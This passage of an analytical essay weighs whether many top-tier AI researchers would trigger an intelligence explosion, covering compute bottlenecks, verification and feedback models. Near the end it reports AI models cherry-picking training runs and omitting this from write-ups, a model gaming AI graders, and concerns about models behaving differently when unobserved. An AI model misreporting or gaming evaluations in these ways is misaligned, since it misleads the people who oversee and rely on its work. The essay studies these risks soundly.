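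- **Counting near-frontier experiments**, each one costs 100 times as much as before, and the company runs 3% as many per employee. It has cut back by a factor of 33 after a hundredfold rise in price, so σ is about 0.8.

The first version is right if a fixed amount of computing stays equally informative as the frontier moves, and the second is right if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest systems. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. They think the data for the first version are better, but they point out that adding training compute to the equation changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

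| Observations used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| All except 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All 27, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the last check moves the first estimate below 1, where a ceiling exists. At 0.89, the ceiling would be about 300-fold. That is too high to matter for human clones, but it might matter for millions of AI researchers.

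The data are weak. Headcounts include sales and office staff as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu took many of their wage figures from job advertisements and salary websites, and partly guessed which chips each company used.

Research compute is the weakest figure. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went into experiments implies that the company used nine times as much for research as for training that year, presumably because that estimate's definition of experiments includes much more training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, since the constant in the equation would absorb it. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates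 could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. Fixing the ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so that equation's very close fit to the data is not good evidence that it is correct.

Even perfect data of this kind would leave out the most important thing about a von Neumann, his ability, because the model treats all employees as equally able and x as fixed. If von Neumann could learn as much from a run at a ten-thousandth of full size as others learn from one at a thousandth, x would rise tenfold, and the laboratory could do ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. With plenty of labour to make use of them, progress could be up to ten times as fast even if σ were zero.

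The weights on the two inputs are also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute takes 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research budget. If σ is 1 and the company spends its money efficiently, the weight on each input equals its share of the budget. With a weight of one-third on labour, the 26-fold rise in labour from the earlier example would make progress 3 times as fast, compared with 5.1 times at equal weights.

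### Why the limit might come late

In a Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson accepts that a hard limit may exist but doubts that it would matter early on. He thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The table shows how much progress speeds up for different increases in labour, assuming equal weights and no parallelisation penalty.

| Rise in labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
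|---|---|---|---|
| 26-fold | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.0 | 20 | 316 |

A thousand human clones would be unlikely to raise labour more than 26-fold, and at that scale the value of σ within Davidson's range makes little difference. It makes a threefold difference once labour has risen 1,000-fold, and a sixteenfold difference at 100,000-fold. A bottleneck that hardly affected the clones could therefore determine whether AIs doing research set off an intelligence explosion.

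Davidson chose his range partly by asking what an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could do on today's chips. He finds it implausible that they would make progress less than 10 times as fast, which rules out a σ below about 0.77. Conversations with AI researchers informed this judgement, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling on the speed-up.

He also expects a chip shortage to limit the gains from better researchers less than the gains from more researchers. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed what would happen if everyone at a company became as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast. If they are right, ability matters a great deal even with the chips companies have now, and von Neumann may have been much more able than the best employee.

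Doubling algorithmic efficiency also lets a company use the same chips to run twice as many experiments on systems of a given capability. Whitfill and Wu's second version leaves out this benefit because it measures experiments against the largest training run, which gains just as much from the better algorithms.

Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and he sees no sign that it did. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over that period, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. But the number of researchers and the total amount of research compute were also rising quickly, which could have made up for the loss.

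*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) offers another explanation for the steady progress. The experiments that leading companies call small have grown, and may now use hundreds of H100 chips each. Such mid-sized runs could be large enough to show which methods will work at full scale. If so, companies can find new methods without frontier runs, but they still need many chips, and the thousand von Neumanns would have to share a limited number of mid-sized runs.

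In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that in less than a year, better software alone could improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would.

### What AI researchers expected

In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave interviews that Forethought published in 2025. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with every copy as able as the original and 30 times as fast, which would increase labour 900-fold. Most of the five named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

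| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace | Time with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarises the answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. The researchers also disagreed about whether the benefit would grow or fade. Over the first three years' worth of progress, the fourth researcher expected a tenfold speed-up and the fifth a threefold one, although the fifth's estimate is the higher of the two in the table.

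They disagreed most about small experiments. When asked how much time the copies would save by running a project's experiments at smaller scales wherever possible, the first researcher guessed 5% and the third guessed a factor of ten. One of the five thought even near-perfect experiments would not be much better than the ones competent researchers already design. Another suspected the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so choosing better experiments could matter enormously.

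Some work would need few experiments. One researcher said that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks, uses little computing power and is limited more by a lack of talent. Another suggested having most of the copies solve problems and write down their results as training data for the next model.

These guesses don't reveal σ, because they fit almost anything from a severe bottleneck to a mild one. With equal weights, a 900-fold rise in labour would speed up algorithmic progress 4.5 times at a σ of 0.7, 10 times at 0.83 and 30 times at 1. The scenario allowed for faster progress than the thought experiment in that the company's computing power kept growing and the copies had their own chips, but the copies were no cleverer than the people they replaced. The sample was also only five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks they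 best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

### Methods that work best at large scale

Some of the most valuable methods in AI improve large systems a great deal but small ones only a little. If most progress comes from such methods, researchers who are short of chips would gain less from each discovery, and their small trials might not reveal which ideas were worth pursuing.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without many of the improvements from that period. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than half, and all of them together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, so the improvements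 partly overlapped.

They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold across the range of sizes they tested. Extending the trend to the scale of large training runs in 2023 gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage. A second change, Chinchilla scaling, corrected how developers divided computing power between larger models and more training text, and gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

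Josephson's team reached a similar conclusion from tests on a smaller version of GPT-2. Three methods that help at every size, including layer normalisation, together made training 3.5 times as efficient. Using earlier studies, the team estimated that the transformer made large systems 10 to 50 times as efficient to train. Josephson also points to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that needed about a tenth as many chip-hours as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Its developers were short of chips, but the methods that helped them most work best at scale.

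The evidence depends on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that they projected their results across about five orders of magnitude. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI considers an important source of progress, and the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

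Some progress has occurred without larger training runs. Epoch AI points to gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge despite using about the same training compute, which implies that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. But by then OpenAI had learned from many far larger systems, which a laboratory limited to GPT-3's training compute could not have done.

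Researchers can sometimes discover scale-dependent methods with little computing power. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM in training runs that a modern chip could in principle finish in seconds, and its lead visibly widened with size. A careful researcher could have spotted that trend. Chinchilla scaling is a harder case, because the old and new recipes performed about equally well at the sizes the original researchers tested. But later work traced their error partly to mistakes of method, such as not counting some of a model's parameters. Someone as quick as von Neumann might have caught those mistakes without more computing power.

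Other methods might show no sign of working in small trials. A researcher Forethought interviewed gave the example of training on human feedback, which improves GPT-3 but might do nothing for GPT-2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning may be similar, since a model has to succeed occasionally before training can reward its successes. Small trials can also make a method look useful when it would do harm at larger scale. The same notes cite a paper which found that filtering out poor training text helps when computing power is scarce but becomes harmful when it is plentiful.

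The notes also give a reason why scale-dependence might favour the von Neumanns. If each increase in computing power makes new methods possible, there may be many methods that nobody has looked for yet at a company that has just expanded its data centres. A thousand excellent researchers who joined it then could find a lot to do before they needed more chips.

### Davidson's argument about measurement

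Scale-dependence can also mislead forecasters, who often use past algorithmic progress to predict what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient when researchers discover it, and 4 times as efficient once training runs are 1,000 times larger. A forecaster who counts the whole fourfold gain as algorithmic progress will expect too much from researchers who can't enlarge their runs.

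Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this bias is real but argues that it is probably small. He guesses that companies compare each new model with the one before, not with designs from a decade ago. In his example, with invented numbers, a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. Using the old methods to match the new model would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the company reports that its methods became about 3.3 times as efficient.

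To correct for scale, the company should test the 2026 methods with only the 2025 amount of computing. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain at a fixed scale is 2.5 times. The growth rate at a fixed scale would then be about a quarter lower than the company reported. The bias is modest because training runs grew only threefold between the two measurements. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues measured gains against the LSTM, so their figures include the effect of all the growth in training runs since the LSTM.

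The correction would be larger at a company whose newest methods depended more on scale. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would show how large the correction is. His argument also concerns the value of methods researchers have already found, so if a small experimental budget makes the next transformer harder to recognise, that loss adds to the bias he describes.

### An experiment that would measure σ

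The most direct way to measure σ would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose such an experiment but expect it to be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. An even cheaper method would be for companies to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

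Doubling would be too small a change, however, to distinguish between the main possibilities. With equal weights and no parallelisation penalty, the formula for σ predicts these speed-ups when compute stays fixed:

| σ | Twice the labour | 16 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 6.3 |

No manager could reliably tell a speed-up of 1.33 from one of 1.46. A sixteenfold change in labour would separate the three cases clearly, and a company could easily arrange that with AI researchers by running 16 copies instead of one. The experimenters would also have to vary compute while holding labour fixed, or they might mistake losses from duplicated work for a shortage of chips.

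A third variable, the size of the model being improved, would help to settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. With the same labour and compute, some teams could work on a small model and others on one 100 times larger. If the teams with the larger model made much less progress, useful experiments would have to get larger as frontier models do. Ho and Whitfill warn that running this test on the largest systems would take as much computing as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

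The researchers would need to differ in ability as well as number. TasteVal gave everyone the same 40 hours of computing, so it can't show whether talent becomes more or less valuable as chips become scarce. Repeating the tasks with budgets of 4 and 400 hours could help answer this. If the best researchers' lead over ordinary ones shrank on the smallest budget, the shortage of chips would be limiting what talent can do, whereas a larger lead would mean that talent was compensating for the shortage.

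## Whether results can be checked fast enough

A laboratory that can run only ten near-frontier tests has to choose which ten ideas to test. Suppose one idea in 100 is good, and small trials let through 90% of the good ideas but also 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 9 good ones and 99 bad ones get through, so ten picked at random from these will include, on average, less than one good idea. A thousand von Neumanns who produced 100,000 ideas of the same quality would do no better, because bad ideas would still outnumber good ones by eleven to one among those that got through. But if they designed trials that let through only 1% of the bad ideas and still 90% of the good ones, about five of the ten ideas tested would be good.

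Verification means finding out whether an idea, result or system is as good as it appears. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 1,099 real research proposals. They warn that without a reliable filter at the proposal stage, AI agents could scale flawed methods instead of speeding up science.

### Checks from cheap to expensive

Researchers have several ways to check their work, and the time each one takes varies enormously. The times below are rough.

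| Check | Usual time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | seconds to hours | works only for claims that people can state exactly |
| Loss on held-out text | minutes, once the model is trained | misses abilities unrelated to predicting text |
| Benchmark | hours | a system can score well without having the skill |
| Judgement by experts | hours to weeks | experts disagree |
| Performance in the world | months to decades | slow, and failures can do harm |

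Loss on held-out text measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers kept out of its training. It is objective and easy to compute, but it would not have revealed the improvement that produced ChatGPT, because that improvement had little to do with predicting ordinary text.

Benchmarks cover more skills but are easier to satisfy by accident or by cheating. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, notes that on the programming benchmark SWE-bench, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Good benchmarks also become less useful as AI improves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

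Experts can judge work that has no score, but not very consistently. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two occasions when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees separately review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

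Some results take much longer to judge. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that even a very capable AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Even in mathematics, where results can be proved, it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough, a point raised in Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos.

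### Mathematics in 2026

AI has improved quickly in mathematics, where results can be checked exactly and with little effort. Patel recalls that in 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026 they had produced hundreds of important results, including a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize.

That problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved it in 88 hours, which adds up to about 100 years of work. They proved that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

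In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, but people only had to check that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof did not rest on any illegitimate assumption.

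If results can be checked exactly, a company can use thousands of researchers without trusting any of them. A failed attempt uses computing time but no mathematician's attention, and one success is enough. A thousand von Neumanns would be most useful under these conditions.

We can't tell from the two proofs how much the number of agents mattered, because nobody has reported how far 100 or 1,000 agents would have got in the same 88 hours. It is also unclear how much people directed the work. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Mathematicians had chosen and precisely stated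 both problems long before any AI worked on them.

### Whether AI research has similar checks

Patel thinks AI research will follow the same course as mathematics. He expects AI systems to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He thinks AI companies need methods that work more than they need new theory, so persistent trial and error could achieve a lot.

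This argument needs measures that track general ability. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests several:

- how well a model predicts held-out text
- how fast it masters a video game it has never seen
- how quickly a system trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity
- how many open mathematical problems it can solve

In a post on X that Patel discusses, Cindy Wu objects that somebody has to define a metric before anyone can improve it. Companies have to turn vague goals into targets that a system can pursue without gaming them, which she calls "most of the game of making AGI". She thinks Patel skips the hard part by saying that AI will automate data production.

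Patel replies that real advances in learning show up on many measures at once. Developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, but the models proved useful in many other areas, much as the transformer spread beyond translation. A method that improved only one score would look suspicious, so a broad set of measures is harder to game than any one of them.

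He also answers the point about data with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and better ways to generate artificial text. AI researchers can do this work without being experts in any other subject.

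That is a good answer for pretraining, where held-out loss provides a steady signal. It is weaker for the later stages, in which models practise tasks for rewards, because someone has to decide what counts as success in each task. Patel's more ambitious measures are also harder to use than they seem. Each test of a new learning method on writing from before 1700 requires a new training run, and a right-or-wrong result gives little guidance until systems come close to succeeding.

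Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of its own development where results are easy to check, such as running finished models more efficiently. They expect it to help less with new model designs, which are harder to check, partly because the benefits of some designs appear only in large trials. Progress could therefore come in a "growth spurt" that runs out. Suppose a company needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes the easily checked one ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if that process needed no computing at all, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would have to come from the process that is harder to check.

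### Tests of open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on research that has no fixed metric. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions, then asked authors of those papers to grade its work. The agent could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a budget for chips.

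The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected it to get stuck in a loop of errors. Its first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors, but it abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. On the question about personas, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On both papers, it left more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

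A separate AI reviewer read the agent's drafts over some fifteen rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats when it should have redesigned the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may already be better at judging research than at producing it, although they cannot tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

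Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with it. They also say they do not know how much progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research of this kind. If most progress comes from improving well-defined measures, as Patel thinks, the rejections matter much less.

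Epoch AI ran a test closer to Patel's picture, a complete research project with a numerical result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two models each received 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

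GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. A generous assessment would put that at 35%, but the model's method made training much slower. Owen and Bye report that Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still did not match its result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper, so the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

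Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its write-up.

Faster researchers can make a useless method look better, because they can pick the best result from more runs. Suppose a method has no effect, but identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 10 runs will make the method look 1.5 points better than it is, and the best of 1,000 will make it look 3.2 points better. One more run of the winner would expose the error. But a company whose researchers hide their failed runs has to check everything they report, which takes up much of the time they were supposed to save.

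These failures are stronger evidence about present AI systems than about von Neumann. A system that gives up on good ideas after five hours is not yet a von Neumann-level researcher, even if it codes better than he could have. TasteVal, where the best model beat the human experts, gave every researcher a problem that came with a score. Capable people would probably have started again after fifteen rejections.

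### Judging proposals before anyone tests them

A group that produces thousands of proposals has to discard most of them without running an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make this kind of choice in AI safety, where many questions can't be tested quickly because they concern systems that nobody has built yet.

Baig, Joren and Benton used Claude Opus 4.6 to write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig et al. kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the raters were strongly confident. They estimate that other researchers would pick the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

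The uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. It did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

Small differences in a judge's accuracy matter a lot when there are many proposals to sort. Suppose a laboratory picks one of 1,024 proposals by a ten-round knockout contest. If the judge chooses correctly 77% of the time and its errors are independent, the best proposal has a 7% chance of winning. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, that chance falls to 0.6%. Real laboratories would use more careful methods, such as judging each pair several times, but repetition does not help when a judge makes the same mistake every time.

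The human labels are uncertain too. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that either the raters or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, although many of the pairs they compared were close in quality. Some disagreements disappeared because one person had misread a proposal, while others were about whether a technique would work. Von Neumanns would read more carefully, but they would still need experiments to find out whether some techniques work.

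AI systems' research proposals seem to be weakest in their specifics. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and general methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. This alone doesn't show that the proposals were worse, since a brilliant idea might match nobody else's, but experts who reviewed them without knowing which were human gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper.

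Choosing research questions may be even harder. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

### Skills that need data from the world

A superintelligence has to far exceed people in nearly every field, and many fields have no quick way to check results. Reed argues that automated AI research inside a data centre would therefore fall short of superintelligence. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He thinks an isolated AI that improved itself against benchmarks would appear to approach superintelligence while getting better mainly at benchmarks.

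Reed assumes that systems become good at what they can practise. Programmers have written billions of lines of code, so models could learn programming from the work itself. For most other jobs, the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the work. For example, Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but does not play it very well. He thinks more efficient learning would not help where the data do not exist. He thinks simulation would not help either, because building a simulator would require knowing in advance how customers, voters or opponents would respond.

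Collecting the missing data could take years. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, a first attempt would need months of recordings and would probably fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, said a shortage of experts already limits its work. One project needs people who are very good at tricking AI systems into following hidden instructions, and the supply of such people is limited.

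Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model of AI progress by distinguishing narrow capability, which a system needs to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. Algorithmic progress could therefore accelerate while growth in broad capability did not, if each further gain in efficiency added less to broad capability. They admit that this division is too neat, since narrow progress would probably extend to mathematics and most programming, and could eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

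Tom Davidson answers the data argument in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He agrees that a trained system often does badly outside the tasks it practised, but he thinks the method it learned by usually carries over. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero learned both games by the same method, playing against itself. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory. Automated researchers could therefore use some digital tasks to develop a better learning method, then test it on very different ones, such as accounting software and unfamiliar games. They would need only a little data from the real world to confirm that it worked there too.

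Such a system would still have to learn each job, but it would need only about as much experience as a person does. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the system would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries, AI could learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. This depends on firms agreeing to share their data, which he considers the bigger uncertainty.

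He expects data problems to slow the explosion itself in two ways. AI systems learned today's methods from millions of human explanations and examples, but nobody will have written any for methods that AI invents. Developers also improve training data by drawing on human experts, which will stop working once AI is better than the experts. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time an explosion took. Human von Neumanns would avoid the first problem, since they could learn a new method from one good paper.

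Davidson argues that such handicaps would delay an explosion without preventing it from accelerating. If successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and poor data make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before. The argument works only if the delay stays proportional to the time each improvement would otherwise take. If each improvement instead needed three extra months of real-world trials, the three would take 15, 9 and 6 months, and no later improvement could take less than three. Whether researchers need such trials depends on how far they can trust their digital tests, and Reed and Davidson disagree about that.

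Davidson makes a larger concession about the period before an explosion, when a lack of data could significantly delay AI systems that can do AI research unaided. Developers have plenty of data on coding but much less that shows good research taste. The thought experiment starts after this stage, when the von Neumanns already exist.

In May 2026, Reed cited Patel as someone who expected an intelligence explosion to require broad deployment. By November, Patel had moved towards the other side of this dispute, arguing that progress in AI research alone could compress everything between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year.

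### Checking a system's aims

Developers also need to know whether a system will pursue the aims they intended, which is harder to check than its ability. A benchmark can show that a new model writes better code, but no score can establish that the model will behave just as well when it is more powerful or believes nobody is watching. Baig, Joren and Benton give detecting deception as an example, because researchers must work out what a model believes and intends.

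As systems improve, people may also lose the ability to inspect their work. Anthropic warns that if models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, it could become very difficult to tell whether the models are acting as intended. Mathematicians can avoid this problem with a proof checker, which works no matter who wrote the proof, but nobody has a formal statement of good aims that a computer could check a model against.

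AI can speed up the parts of safety research that have a score, such as making models resist attempts to trick them. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul calls for more safety benchmarks because AI companies are already automating capability research wherever they can measure it. The post concedes that some questions are hard to measure, including whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models. People would still have to decide which scores are worth improving.

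A thousand von Neumanns could therefore widen the gap between what a company can build and what it can trust. Suppose they produce a better system every month, and a thorough examination of one system's aims takes six months. By the time the first examination ends, six newer systems exist. If each system helped to build the next, a fault in one could have spread to all the later ones. The company would have to wait, find a faster way to examine systems, or use systems whose aims it had not checked.

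Human von Neumanns could question one another about what they had built. If the von Neumanns were AI systems, the company would have to check the researchers as well as their results. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what its user wants. An AI researcher that did this would be especially dangerous in safety work, where the people in charge often have only a convincing report to go on.

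## When a gain in talent compounds

Unlike human clones, AI researchers can use what they discover to multiply themselves. If they find a way to run their own software on half as many chips, the company can run twice as many researchers on the same hardware, and the larger group can look for the next improvement. This feedback could turn a one-off gain in talent into progress that keeps accelerating, but only if the workforce grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

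### The step missing from Good's argument

Good's 1965 argument leaves out that condition. Cunningham and colleagues object that a machine that can design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion if ideas get harder to find or some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the gap with a toy model in their 2025 report for Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The two researchers need three months for the first of these doublings, and the resulting four need four and a half months for the second. Each generation designs a better one, as Good expected, but each improvement takes longer than the last.

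Now suppose the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. The researchers finish them in 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Machines design better machines in both versions of the model, but only this version explodes, because each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before. Good's argument needs this condition as an extra premise.

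### The feedback condition

The research equation gives the same result in a more general form. With a fixed team, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, R^λ / A^β, falls as A^(−β). If AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of efficiency doubles their number, R rises in proportion to A:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate then rises over time only if λ/β is greater than 1. Eth and Davidson call this ratio r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage every year.

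The table shows three cases. In each, β is 1, A starts at 1, and the initial growth rate is an invented 10 a year. If that rate held, efficiency would double about every 25 days.

| Who does the research | A after t years | First three doublings, in days | Doublings in year 1 | Doublings in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed team | 1 + 10t | 37, 73, 146 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| AI systems, λ = 0.8 | (1 + 2t)⁵ | 27, 31, 36 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
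| AI systems, λ = 1.2 | 1/(1 − 2t)⁵ | 24, 21, 18 | infinite after 6 months | – |

Duplicated work normally keeps λ at 1 or below, but here a λ of 1.2 represents AI researchers who become more able as well as more numerous. For example, if each doubling of efficiency multiplied their useful labour by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and the parallelisation penalty were 0.8, the combined exponent would be 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2.

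The equation's infinite value at six months means, in practice, that progress keeps speeding up until it reaches a limit that the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of data or the most that any software could do on those chips.

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. After 30 days, efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.8 with the fixed team, 2.1 with weak feedback and 2.5 with strong feedback. After 150 days the factors are 5, 20 and about 5,600. A company that had just automated its research could therefore be well into an explosion before its measurements showed one.

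Even feedback too weak to cause an explosion makes the effect of a gain in talent last much longer. In the earlier example, a fixed group of von Neumanns made progress five times as fast, but growth returned to its old rate once A had risen fivefold. If a workforce of AI systems with λ at 0.8 got the same fivefold gain, growth would not return to its old rate until A had risen 3,125-fold.

All this assumes that labour is the only input. Suppose labour and research compute have equal weights, σ is 1 and the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises R by a factor of only √2, and acceleration requires λ/β > 2. If labour's weight is one-third, λ/β has to exceed 3.

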